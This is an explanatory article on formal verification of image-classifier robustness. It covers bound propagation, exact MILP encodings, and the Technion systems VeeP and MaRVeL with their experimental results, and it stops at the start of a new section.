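# Dana Drachsler-Cohen and Anan Kabaha on semantic-feature and global robustness verification of neural networks

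## Robustness around a single image and how it is proved

Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler-Cohen are computer scientists at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. They work on neural network verification, which means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a set, whereas testing tries only a sample. Between 2022 and 2024 they published three systems for image classifiers: VeeP, which proves robustness to changes of brightness, contrast and color; MaRVeL, which finds the largest safe region around one input; and VHAGaR, which gives a guarantee for every confidently classified input. Drachsler-Cohen earlier worked on AI2, a 2018 system from a group around ETH Zurich that applied abstract interpretation, an established way of proving things about ordinary programs, to neural networks.

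### Local robustness and the margin

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel in grayscale and three per pixel in color. It scores each class in a fixed set and outputs the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

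An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class, and the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains why verification research came to focus on this failure. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so it is impossible to prove that a network recognizes cats correctly. But researchers can state mathematically that a small change to the picture should not change the network's answer, and then try to prove that the network meets this requirement.

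*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a perturbation as a rule for changing an input, with limits on how large the change may be. The neighborhood of an input is the set of all inputs that the perturbation can produce from it. A classifier is locally robust in a neighborhood if it gives every input there the same class. Most of the literature studies one kind of neighborhood, the epsilon-ball, in which every pixel may change independently by at most epsilon. If epsilon is 0.03, for example, a pixel with value 0.50 can take any value from 0.47 to 0.53. A feature neighborhood instead contains the inputs produced by changing one or two visible properties, such as brightness or hue.

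A classifier can be locally robust under this definition even when it is wrong. For example, it may classify an image of a ship, and every other image in the neighborhood, as a truck. Some researchers therefore also require the predicted class to be correct.

Verifiers use the margin of a class: its score minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the scores 4.1 for ship, 2.6 for truck and −0.3 for deer. The margin of "ship" is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5, and the margin of "truck" is −1.5. If a change to the picture gives the scores 3.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the margin of "ship" falls to 0.2, but the picture is still classified as a ship. If a further change gives 2.9, 3.3 and 0.1, the margin is −0.4 and the changed picture is an adversarial example. To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the smallest margin of the original class anywhere in the neighborhood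 is above zero. All three systems use the margin, though its name varies between the papers: sensitivity, robustness level or class confidence. It is a difference of raw scores and has no fixed scale, so a margin of 1.5 may be large for one network and small for another.

### Bound propagation

A neighborhood holds far too many inputs to try one by one, so a verifier has to analyze them all together. A verifier is sound if it never reports a neighborhood as robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "robust" or "not robust".

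Bound-propagation verifiers are sound and fast but incomplete. They start with the limits on each pixel and compute limits layer by layer up to the scores. Weighted sums are easy to handle because they keep linear relations linear. The verifier has to approximate the ReLU, however, because it bends at zero.

If a neuron's weighted sum *s* can lie anywhere from −2 to 4 over the neighborhood, its output is *z* = max(0, *s*), whose graph is a bent line. A typical bound-propagation verifier replaces this bent line with two straight ones, an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper line runs from (−2, 0) to (4, 4), which gives *z* ≤ ⅔(*s* + 2). The lower bound might be *z* ≥ 0. These bounds allow many combinations of *s* and *z* that the neuron never produces. At *s* = 0, for example, the real output is 0, but the bounds allow anything up to 1.33.

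Now suppose that *s* also reaches the output by another path through the network, and that the margin is 0.5 + *z* − 0.5*s*. In the real network the margin is smallest at *s* = 0, where it equals 0.5, so the neighborhood is robust. But the verifier bounds *z* from below only by *z* ≥ 0. This bound permits *s* = 4 with *z* = 0, which cannot occur in the real network and gives a margin of −1.5. Using *z* ≥ *s* as the lower line also fails, because it permits *s* = −2 with *z* = −2, which gives −0.5. In both cases the computed limit is below zero although no adversarial example exists. The verifier cannot distinguish this from a real failure, so it returns "unknown".

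The limit *z* ≥ 0.5*s*, which is also valid for a ReLU, would have worked here because it gives a margin of exactly 0.5. Several current verifiers search for good slopes like this one. In a deep network, though, the slack from each neuron carries into the next layer, and good slopes alone often leave too much of it.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report how many robust neighborhoods an incomplete verifier failed to prove. They tested 88 correctly classified images on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with epsilon at 0.1. A complete verifier proved that 69 of the 88 neighborhoods were robust. DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, could prove only 56, leaving 13 robust neighborhoods unproved.

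### The exact encoding

The alternative is to describe the bend exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables are real numbers and others can only be 0 or 1. Their encoding is the one that later Technion work builds on. For a ReLU whose weighted sum *s* lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, it adds one yes/no variable *a* and four constraints:

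- *z* ≥ 0
- *z* ≥ *s*
- *z* ≤ *u* · *a*
- *z* ≤ *s* − *l* · (1 − *a*)

If *a* = 1, the last constraint becomes *z* ≤ *s*, which together with *z* ≥ *s* forces *z* = *s*, the active side of the ReLU. If *a* = 0, the third constraint becomes *z* ≤ 0, and since *z* ≥ 0 as well, *z* must be 0. The wrong choice of *a* leads to a contradiction. For example, if *a* = 1 and *s* is negative, *z* would have to be both negative and at least 0.

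The constraints are exact only because *a* must be 0 or 1. If *a* could be ⅓ in the example neuron, where *l* = −2 and *u* = 4, the constraints at *s* = 0 would allow *z* to be as high as 1.33, the same slack that the upper straight line left. Tjeng and colleagues note that allowing fractions gives back an approximation already known from earlier work.

To check a neighborhood, the verifier adds constraints that limit the pixel values and require some other class to score at least as high as the original one. It then passes all the constraints to a general-purpose solver. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the neighborhood is robust. If it finds a solution, the pixel values in that solution are an adversarial example. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete.

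The solver can be slow, because *n* yes/no variables have 2ⁿ combinations and in the worst case its work grows at that rate. Fifty variables already give about a thousand trillion combinations. If a ReLU's weighted sum stays positive over the whole neighborhood, or stays negative, the neuron is stable and a linear equation describes it. Only unstable neurons need a yes/no variable, so computing tight limits *l* and *u* before the solver starts can reduce its work.

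Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds first, then tighter ones only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. On one MNIST classifier with epsilon at 0.1, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of just the neighborhood, the average rose to 58 seconds. They also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though a large share of those neurons were stable and added almost no work for the solver. A time limit also removes part of a complete verifier's advantage, because a verifier that runs out of time leaves the question open, as an incomplete one can.

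Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that when a verifier ignores the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, one can systematically find inputs that refute its robustness proofs, even if the verifier is complete.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The strongest verifiers now combine the two approaches. They run bound propagation on graphics processors and, where the answer is "unknown", split the problem into cases. For the example neuron, *z* is exactly 0 in the case where *s* is below zero, and exactly *s* in the case where *s* is above zero. The smallest margin is 0.5 in each case, so the proof succeeds. This technique, called branch and bound, restores completeness, but the amount of computation can again double with every split.

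Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Eighteen problems on one network is a small sample, but the network is far larger than any in the Technion papers.

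Results on other networks were less complete. On TinyImageNet, a set of small color pictures in 200 classes, the network had 3.6 million parameters and the tools had 100 seconds per picture. The best tool, Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 178 of 200 problems, 139 by proof and 39 by finding an adversarial example. On a new set of 60 deliberately hard problems, α,β-CROWN settled 38, or 63%. This understates the tool's ability, because 18 of the 60 were problems on which it had already run out of time in an earlier trial. That trial covered 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% remained unsettled.

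Those 60,000 problems came from networks trained for provable robustness, and such training lowers accuracy. One of the networks, for CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes), classified 57% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness at epsilon 8/255 for only 35%. Bosman, Berger and colleagues state in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that current verifiers do not scale to the largest networks in use, which have billions of parameters.

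Verifiers that rely on a MILP solver alone work at a much smaller scale. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, for example, tested their 2025 system, BaVerLy, on networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLUs. BaVerLy saves time by checking several images together. It analyzes each image's epsilon-ball separately up to a middle layer, then passes the whole group through the remaining layers, with one extra yes/no variable per image. If the solver finds no adversarial solution, every ball in the group is robust. If it finds one, the extra variables show which image it belongs to, and BaVerLy checks that image alone before continuing with the rest.

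BaVerLy groups images that activate nearly the same neurons, because a ReLU that is active for one image and inactive for another becomes unstable when the two are verified together, and unstable neurons slow the solver. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as checking images one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast. In the best case, verifying 100 images of the digit 1 on a network of 500 ReLUs took under 6 hours instead of almost 24, which is still about three and a half minutes per image on a very small network.

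### What a proof about one epsilon-ball leaves open

Visible changes such as brightening alter pixels together, but an epsilon-ball lets each pixel vary independently. Brightening adds the same number to every pixel, so a brightness neighborhood has one free quantity, while an epsilon-ball around an MNIST image has 784. A ball with epsilon 0.2 contains every version of the image whose brightness has shifted by up to 0.2, so a proof for the ball would cover them all. But the ball also contains every pattern of noise of that strength, and a classifier that handles brightening well may fail on some of those patterns. For its CIFAR-10 network, BaVerLy used an epsilon of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a brightness change to see. VeeP works with the feature neighborhood itself.

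A uniform epsilon also excludes some changes that are safe. Bosman and colleagues estimate the largest epsilon at which a verifier can prove robustness for each image, by trying larger and smaller values in turn. The most sensitive pixel can limit this value for the whole image. If changing one pixel on the stroke of a digit by more than 0.05 can alter the class, epsilon cannot exceed 0.05, even if a pixel in the corner could go from black to white without effect. MaRVeL allows each pixel to have its own limits.

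A proof of robustness around one image does not extend to other images. Bosman and colleagues found that the largest safe epsilon varied from image to image, in a similar pattern for training and test images. This supports a statistical expectation about a new image, but not a proof. Checking more images does not solve the problem, because, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen argue, the space of possible images has too many dimensions for any practical number of neighborhoods to cover, and each neighborhood takes time to verify. VHAGaR instead considers all inputs and searches for the margin above which a given perturbation cannot change any input's class.

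## VeeP: proving robustness to changes of brightness, contrast and color

VeeP works on visible changes that a formula can describe. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) defines a feature as a function that takes a picture *x* and a number *d*, the diameter, and returns a changed picture *f*(*x*, *d*). At *d* = 0 the picture is unchanged. The feature neighborhood of *x* with diameter *D* contains every picture *f*(*x*, *d*) with *d* between 0 and *D*.

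Brightness adds *d* to every pixel and caps the result at 1. Contrast changes the difference between light and dark areas. Hue moves each color around the color wheel, saturation makes colors stronger or grayer, and lightness moves them toward white or black. VeeP takes a picture, a feature and a target diameter, and looks for the largest diameter, up to the target, at which it can prove that the class stays the same.

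### Encoding the feature as a layer

Many verifiers accept only a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Enclosing a feature neighborhood in such a box causes false alarms, for the same reason an epsilon-ball does.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.4, and a classifier's margin is 0.2 plus the first pixel minus the second. The margin is 0.3, and brightening doesn't change it because both pixels rise by the same amount. But if the brightness may rise by up to 0.4, the box enclosing the brightened pictures also contains the picture with values 0.5 and 0.8, whose margin is −0.1. Even a complete verifier would report this picture as an adversarial example, which is correct for the box, although brightening the original picture cannot produce it.

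Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, solved this problem with a system called Semantify-NN. It adds a layer in front of the classifier that computes the changed picture from the diameter. For brightness, the layer turns a pixel with original value *x* into ReLU(*x* + *d*) − ReLU(*x* + *d* − 1). If *x* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.2, the result is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, the maximum pixel value. The extended network has a single input, *d*, so an ordinary verifier can analyze a box with one entry. In the two-pixel example, the margin becomes 0.2 + (0.5 + *d*) − (0.4 + *d*), and *d* cancels out. For a given picture, hue, saturation and lightness also follow straight lines with a few bends, so ReLUs can express them.

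On one fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness to an average lightness change of 0.00043 with the enclosing box and 0.047 with the extra layer, about a hundred times as much. When they also split the range into parts, they reached 0.244, close to the 0.263 at which a search found adversarial examples. They used 200 test pictures and checked each against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than proving robustness against all wrong classes.

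### Why long ranges need splitting

A feature neighborhood has only one free quantity, *d*, but testing even a very large number of its values cannot prove robustness. Mohapatra and colleagues explain why, using rotation as their example. A million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° still leave gaps of 0.00009°, and an adversarial angle could lie in any of them.

A verifier covers the gaps, but a bound-propagation verifier's bounds become too loose over a long range. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that when such a verifier shows a set of pictures to be robust in one pass, its proof covers every pixel-by-pixel mixture of those pictures too. For example, half a turn of the color wheel changes pure red to cyan, and the average of the two is gray. A single pass over that half turn would therefore have to prove that the classifier gives a gray version the same class. If the classifier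 gives the gray version a different class, the pass must fail, even if no change of hue alone can change the classification.

The remedy is to divide the range into shorter parts and prove each one separately. The two common ways to do this before VeeP both waste time. One is branch and bound, which tries the whole range first and then halves any part that fails. Suppose the target diameter is 0.2 and the verifier can handle any part up to 0.0139 long. Branch and bound fails once at 0.2, twice at 0.1, four times at 0.05 and eight times at 0.025 before it succeeds on sixteen parts of 0.0125. Fifteen of its 31 verifier calls prove nothing, and these are on the longer parts, which tend to be the slowest to analyze.

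Uniform splitting cuts the range into equal parts, which requires choosing their length in advance. If the verifier can handle only parts of length 0.002 in one difficult stretch, uniform splitting needs 100 parts, most of them much shorter than necessary.

### How VeeP chooses each step

VeeP moves along the range in steps, starting from zero, and uses two curves to predict how long each step should be. It submits the steps to GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors.

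The first is the proof velocity, the diameter proved per unit of time. A failed step has velocity zero. GPUPoly takes about the same time for all short steps, so velocity at first increases with step size. For larger steps, GPUPoly does extra work to tighten its bounds, and the time grows roughly exponentially. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore model the velocity of a step of diameter *d* as V(*d*) = *a*·*d*·exp(−*b*·*d*), which peaks at *d* = 1/*b* and then falls.

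The second curve is the margin that the verifier can guarantee over the step, which is the lower bound on the original class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score. A longer step makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU makes the margin fall faster. VeeP models the margin as S(*d*) = *p* + *q*·exp(*r*·*d*). Both formulas are empirical rather than proven, but they fitted well for the three verifiers that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tried.

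Each round of VeeP then runs as follows:

1. It fits the two curves to recent steps. One point on the margin curve, S(0), costs almost nothing, because it is the margin of the picture at the current position and needs only one run of the classifier. The other points come from the last two steps, with their margins shifted to match the new starting point.
2. It picks the *d* with the highest predicted velocity among those with a positive predicted margin.
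3. It corrects the prediction. If a shorter step failed recently, VeeP falls back to the last length that succeeded or the last that failed, whichever is smaller. It also subtracts a small constant, and it never goes below a minimum step of 0.00001.
4. It calls GPUPoly. If the proof succeeds, the proven range grows by *d*. If it fails, VeeP tries a shorter step from the same position.

VeeP stops when it reaches the target or when a step of the minimum length fails. The first two steps have preset lengths because VeeP has no data yet to fit. For one ImageNet image, these lengths were 0.0001 and 0.001, and the first predicted step was 0.0028.

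Suppose, as an invented example, that VeeP has proved the range up to a brightness change of 0.05, and the fit gives *b* = 50, *p* = 2, *q* = −0.5 and *r* = 100. The predicted velocity peaks at a step of 1/50 = 0.02, but the predicted margin there is 2 − 0.5·exp(2), or about −1.7, so that step would probably fail. The predicted margin reaches zero where exp(100·*d*) = 4, at *d* ≈ 0.0139. VeeP therefore chooses a step just below that, say 0.0138, where the predicted velocity is still 94% of its peak. If GPUPoly proves the step, the range extends to 0.0638. If it fails, the range stays at 0.05 and the failed step becomes a new point for the next fit.

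With two features, such as brightness and contrast, the target is a rectangle, and each step is a square with the same *d* in both directions. VeeP lays a row of squares along the brightness axis, starts the next row on top of it, and continues until it has covered the rectangle or can go no further. This takes many more steps than a single feature does. On ResNetTiny, a CIFAR-10 network with 311,000 neurons, brightness alone took 7.9 minutes per picture on one graphics processor, while brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight.

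### What VeeP proves and what it assumes

If the underlying verifier is sound, every neighborhood that VeeP returns is robust. Each successful step begins where the proven range ends, so the steps leave no gap. This guarantee doesn't depend on the fitted curves, because GPUPoly checks every step regardless of its predicted margin. A wrong prediction slows verification, because a step that is too long fails and one that is too short extends the proven range only slightly.

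The upper end of the range is less certain. When VeeP cannot verify a step of 0.00001, it treats the step as containing an adversarial example. This is usually plausible, because bound propagation loses little precision over so short a step. But verification could also fail because the classifier's margin comes very close to zero without crossing it. A result of 0.39 therefore proves robustness up to 0.39 but does not prove that the classifier fails just beyond it.

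### Experiments

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested 14 combinations of network and feature with 50 pictures each, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture they searched a grid for the nearest adversarial example along the feature and used its diameter as the target. No verifier can prove robustness beyond this target. Most runs had a 90-minute limit on one graphics processor. On average VeeP proved 96% of the target diameter in 29 minutes. Branch and bound proved 74% in 54 minutes, and uniform splitting 73% in 62 minutes.

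The results behind the averages differ widely. The last two rows of this table come from a separate test on ten pictures, with three hours on eight graphics processors.

| Network and feature | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny, saturation | 98% in 5.6 min | 100% in 21 min | 96% in 69 min |
| ResNetTiny, hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
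| AlexNetTiny, lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |
| AlexNetTiny, hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| AlexNet, brightness | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min | not run |
| AlexNet, lightness | 93% in 162 min | 3% in 180 min | not run |

Branch and bound also succeeds on easy problems, but more slowly, and for saturation on ResNetTiny it proved slightly more than VeeP. VeeP's advantage is greatest on the ImageNet networks, AlexNetTiny with 444,000 neurons and AlexNet with 600,000. Its weakest result, 78% for hue on AlexNetTiny, is more than twice that of either baseline. The changes covered by the proofs are also easy to see. For brightness on AlexNet, the average target was 0.42, or 42% of the way from black to white.

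In a second experiment, without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also simulated an ideal greedy splitter, using a grid search to find the best length for each step and excluding the search time. VeeP took 1.2 times as long as this ideal splitter, so better predictions could save little more time.

All the methods used GPUPoly and the same feature layers, so the comparison is a fair test of how to split a feature range. It does not include verifiers that also split on individual neurons, such as α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can now handle trigonometric functions and transformers, so it might replace GPUPoly inside VeeP, though the two curves might not fit its behavior. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were also trained on adversarial examples, and VeeP may do less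 well on networks that were not.

### Richer changes, weaker guarantees

VeeP's implementation handles one picture at a time and at most two features. Separate proofs for brightness and for hue do not cover a picture in which both change. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that testers cannot infer the combined effect of several perturbations from independent tests.

The feature also needs a formula, preferably a simple one. Rotation has a formula, but Mohapatra and colleagues found it so far from linear that plain splitting would take about 40,000 parts. They proved robustness to rotations of 11° to 15° on two CIFAR-10 networks by sharing work between parts. The search found adversarial examples only at 31° to 38°. VeeP's experiments do not include rotation. Nobody has a formula for a dust storm or a different vehicle on the road.

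Recent work covers such changes by testing. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) use an image-editing model to change one property of a picture, such as the color of a vehicle, the background or the weather. For each requirement, they take 100 pictures and edit each one ten times per feature. One requirement for a driving network was that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane. When the editing model turned that vehicle green, the network violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests. VeeP could not have found this failure, because its color features change the whole picture.

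Of the tests that Mozumder and colleagues counted, 16.3% revealed a failure. They left out several combinations, such as background changes for four of the driving requirements, because these caused no failures in the first round. In an automatic check, only 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement, so some of the failures may come from faulty edits. A network that passes tests on a thousand edits may also still fail on the next one.

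*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to provide some form of guarantee. This method classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The resulting certificates cover changes made through an image generator, but they are statistical and apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, study models that turn pictures and text into vectors in a shared space and choose the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. A pair of text prompts defines a change, such as making a dumpling more triangular, and a formula gives the exact points at which the label switches. For one picture of gyoza, the label stayed the same until the change reached 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, then became "samosa". The calculation is exact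 for the vectors, but it applies to real photographs only if the model gives a picture of a more triangular gyoza the vector calculated from the prompts. The method can allow for a mismatch, but the user has to choose its size, which Yang and colleagues do not measure.

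## MaRVeL: finding the largest safe region around one input

Unlike VeeP, which changes pixels together according to a formula, MaRVeL lets them change independently. An epsilon-ball does this too, but MaRVeL gives each pixel its own limits. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) defines an interval specification as a box around an input. Entry *i* may take any value from a lower limit *lᵢ* to an upper limit *uᵢ*, a range that contains its original value. A robust box is maximal if widening any limit would make the box include an adversarial example.

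One input usually has many maximal boxes. Suppose an input has two entries, both 0.2, and keeps its class as long as the first entry plus twice the second is at most 1. Entries cannot go below 0. The box [0, 0.6] by [0, 0.2] is maximal because its corner (0.6, 0.2) lies on the boundary. The box [0, 0.2] by [0, 0.4] is also maximal, but smaller. The experiments measure size by average diameter, which is the mean width of the intervals. The first box has an average diameter of 0.4 and the second 0.3, while the largest epsilon-ball has a diameter of 0.27. MaRVeL looks for the largest maximal box.

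### Why earlier methods stop short

The largest epsilon-ball is defined by one number, so a binary search can find it with a few verifier calls. A box over *n* entries has 2*n* limits, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is too many to search by trying combinations. The search needs a gradient, which measures how the margin responds to a small change in each limit.

An exact MILP verifier does not supply a gradient, because its yes/no variables make its result change in jumps. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore approximated the network by enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines, which turned the guaranteed margin into a formula they could differentiate. Their boxes were centered on the input, a restriction that Li, Ji and colleagues dropped in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness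 for Neural Networks*. If a one-number input of 0.3 changes class just above 0.5, a centered interval can reach only from 0.1 to 0.5, while an uncentered one can reach from 0 to 0.5.

Both methods stop before they reach the decision boundary, where the classifier switches class. The approximation is loose, so the guaranteed margin falls to zero while the real margin is still positive, and the box cannot grow further. The gradient is that of the approximated network, so it may also point the search in a poor direction.

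### How MaRVeL steers an exact verifier

MaRVeL keeps the MILP verifier and gets its gradient from the verifier's output. The verifier returns the smallest margin in a box and the input where that margin occurs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call such inputs the weakest points. Computing the real classifier's gradient at a single input takes only one forward and one backward pass. The researchers call the method oracle-guided numerical optimization, in which an optimizer generates candidate boxes and the verifier, as the oracle, checks them.

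The search starts with a box that contains only the original input, then repeats these steps:

1. The verifier checks the box and returns the weakest points for each class that comes close to winning.
2. If the box is robust, MaRVeL saves it. If not, MaRVeL goes back to the last robust box and freezes some of its limits.
3. MaRVeL averages the gradients at the weakest points, giving more weight to points with smaller margins, and adds the gradient of the box's size.
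4. It moves all the limits a small step in the resulting direction, keeping the original input inside the box and the frozen limits in place.

The size gradient pushes every limit outward, and the margin gradient pushes the box away from its weakest points. Suppose a box has two entries, and at its weakest point the margin rises by 0.6 per unit of the first entry and falls by 0.8 per unit of the second. MaRVeL scales the two gradients to almost equal length and adds them. In units of the step size, the first entry's upper limit then moves by +1.84 and its lower limit by −0.16. The second entry's upper limit moves by −0.12 and its lower limit by −2.12. The box therefore grows mostly toward higher values of the first entry and lower values of the second, where the margin is larger. If a box fails or grows too slowly, MaRVeL reduces the weight of the margin gradient.

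Freezing limits keeps the search from including the same adversarial example again. An adversarial example in a failed box must lie outside the last robust box in at least one entry. MaRVeL finds every limit that had to move to let the example in and fixes it at its last robust value. It also freezes limits that reach the end of the allowed range, such as a pixel value of 1. The search ends when all limits are frozen or when the weight of the margin gradient drops below a set minimum.

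MaRVeL speeds up the verifier calls in two ways. It first screens the classes with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier. If DeepPoly proves that a class cannot overtake the original one anywhere in the box, MaRVeL skips the MILP for that class. It also encodes only some neurons exactly. In the experiments, it gave yes/no variables to at most 200 neurons per layer, choosing those with the widest range between their bounds, and used DeepPoly's straight-line bounds for the rest. It stopped each MILP after 100 seconds.

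### A worked example

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen trace the search on a small classifier with ten classes and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The search starts from the point (0.075, 0.93), which belongs to class 7.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The box is the point itself. DeepPoly rules out all rival classes except class 8, leaving one MILP instead of nine. |
| 25 | The box [0.075, 0.32] by [0.75, 1] is robust. The second entry's upper limit has reached 1 and freezes. |
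| 55 | The box [0.075, 0.61] by [0.65, 1] approaches class 8. The gradient at the weakest point, (0.075, 0.66), pushes the box right and up. |
| 86 | The box also approaches class 6, so there are now two weakest points, (0.065, 0.65) and (0.87, 0.64). |
| 89 | The box fails, with an adversarial example at (0.88, 0.649). The first entry's upper limit freezes at 0.878 and the second entry's lower limit at 0.649. |
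| 90 | The box fails again, at (0.055, 0.649). The first entry's lower limit freezes at 0.065. |

Once all four limits are frozen, MaRVeL returns the box [0.065, 0.878] by [0.649, 1]. The box is maximal, but its average diameter of 0.58 is 7% below the optimum, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found with an exhaustive grid search. MaRVeL follows only one path outward, so it can miss a larger maximal box.

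### When the box is really maximal

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that MaRVeL's box is maximal if the verifier is exact, the steps are small enough, and the search ends because every limit is frozen. After each failure, MaRVeL must also freeze only the smallest set of limits that excludes all the adversarial examples it has just found. They argue that the size gradient keeps pushing every free limit outward, so a limit can stop only at the end of its range or where it excludes an adversarial example. The theorem does not guarantee that the box is the largest of the maximal boxes.

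The implementation departs from these conditions by freezing every limit that helped to let in an adversarial example, although freezing one of them would exclude it. At step 89, either of the two limits would have been enough. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen chose this rule because adversarial examples cluster, so excluding one at a time leads to many more failed boxes. With a time limit of one hour, the more permissive rules they tried reached at most 80% of the average diameter. But freezing every such limit weakens the guarantee, because only one limit in each separate group of frozen limits is certain to be maximal. For a picture with 1,568 limits, the guarantee may cover very few of them.

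Partial encoding weakens the result further, because the verifier can reject a box that is robust. Layers of 50 or 100 neurons fit within the limit of 200, so they are encoded exactly, but the larger networks in the experiments are encoded only partially. The time limits can also end the search early.

None of this makes the returned box unsafe, because MaRVeL returns only a box that the verifier has proved robust. If a MILP runs out of time, the proof must rest on the solver's guaranteed lower bound on the margin, because the lowest margin found so far does not rule out a lower one elsewhere in the box. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that the time limit does not affect soundness.

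Verified explanations, which identify the pixels a classification depends on, have the same gap between theory and practice. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) note that the usual definition of an optimal explanation assumes a complete verifier, while real verifiers time out. They sort pixels into those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier found a change of class, and those left unknown. A similar label on each of MaRVeL's limits would show whether it was set by a real adversarial example or by the verifier failing to reach an answer.

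### Experiments

The first test used synthetic data with two input entries, where a grid search can find the optimal box. Over 100 inputs, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average diameter, compared with at most 26% for the two earlier methods. MaRVeL took 12.1 seconds per input, and the earlier methods took 7.8.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen then used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of harmless and malicious PDF files, each described by 135 features. They ran 50 inputs per network with a limit of one hour each. On seven fully connected networks with 100 to 800 neurons, MaRVeL's average diameters were 5.1 times those of the earlier methods. These rows show the range:

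| Network | MaRVeL's box | Largest epsilon-ball, MILP verifier | Li and colleagues' box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 100 neurons | 0.91 in 42 min | 0.35 | 0.17 in 0.14 min |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.196 in 42 min | 0.073 | 0.027 in 0.5 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 neurons | 0.037 in 22 min | 0.028 | 0.015 in 1.3 min |
| CIFAR-10, 800 neurons | 0.047 in 21 min | 0.015 | 0.007 in 3.2 min |

Much of the gain comes from the verifier rather than the search for a better shape. On all seven networks, even the plain epsilon-ball that the MILP verifier could prove safe was wider than the earlier methods' boxes, by a factor of about 2.2 on average. Letting each limit vary increased the width by roughly another factor of 2.2.

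MaRVeL took 34 minutes per input on average, 19.9 times as long as the earlier methods. When it stopped at the first failed box, it took 8 minutes, and its diameters were still more than 3.7 times as large as theirs. Across all the networks, continuing with frozen limits made the boxes 1.8 times as wide. A faster verifier, such as one based on branch and bound, might now shorten the running time.

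The earlier methods' code did not support convolutional networks, so the experiments on five such networks, with 1,188 to 4,368 neurons, compare MaRVeL only with epsilon-balls. MaRVeL's boxes were 3.1 times as wide, but on the largest CIFAR-10 network their average diameter was still only 0.005, little more than 1/255.

The boxes can also show which parts of a picture a network is sensitive to. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged each pixel's interval over 50 pictures. In the earlier methods' boxes, background pixels appeared to tolerate the most change, whereas MaRVeL's boxes were widest at some pixels of the object. Loose bounds can therefore mislead about where a network is robust, as well as how robust it is.

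### Other shapes, and inputs nobody has seen

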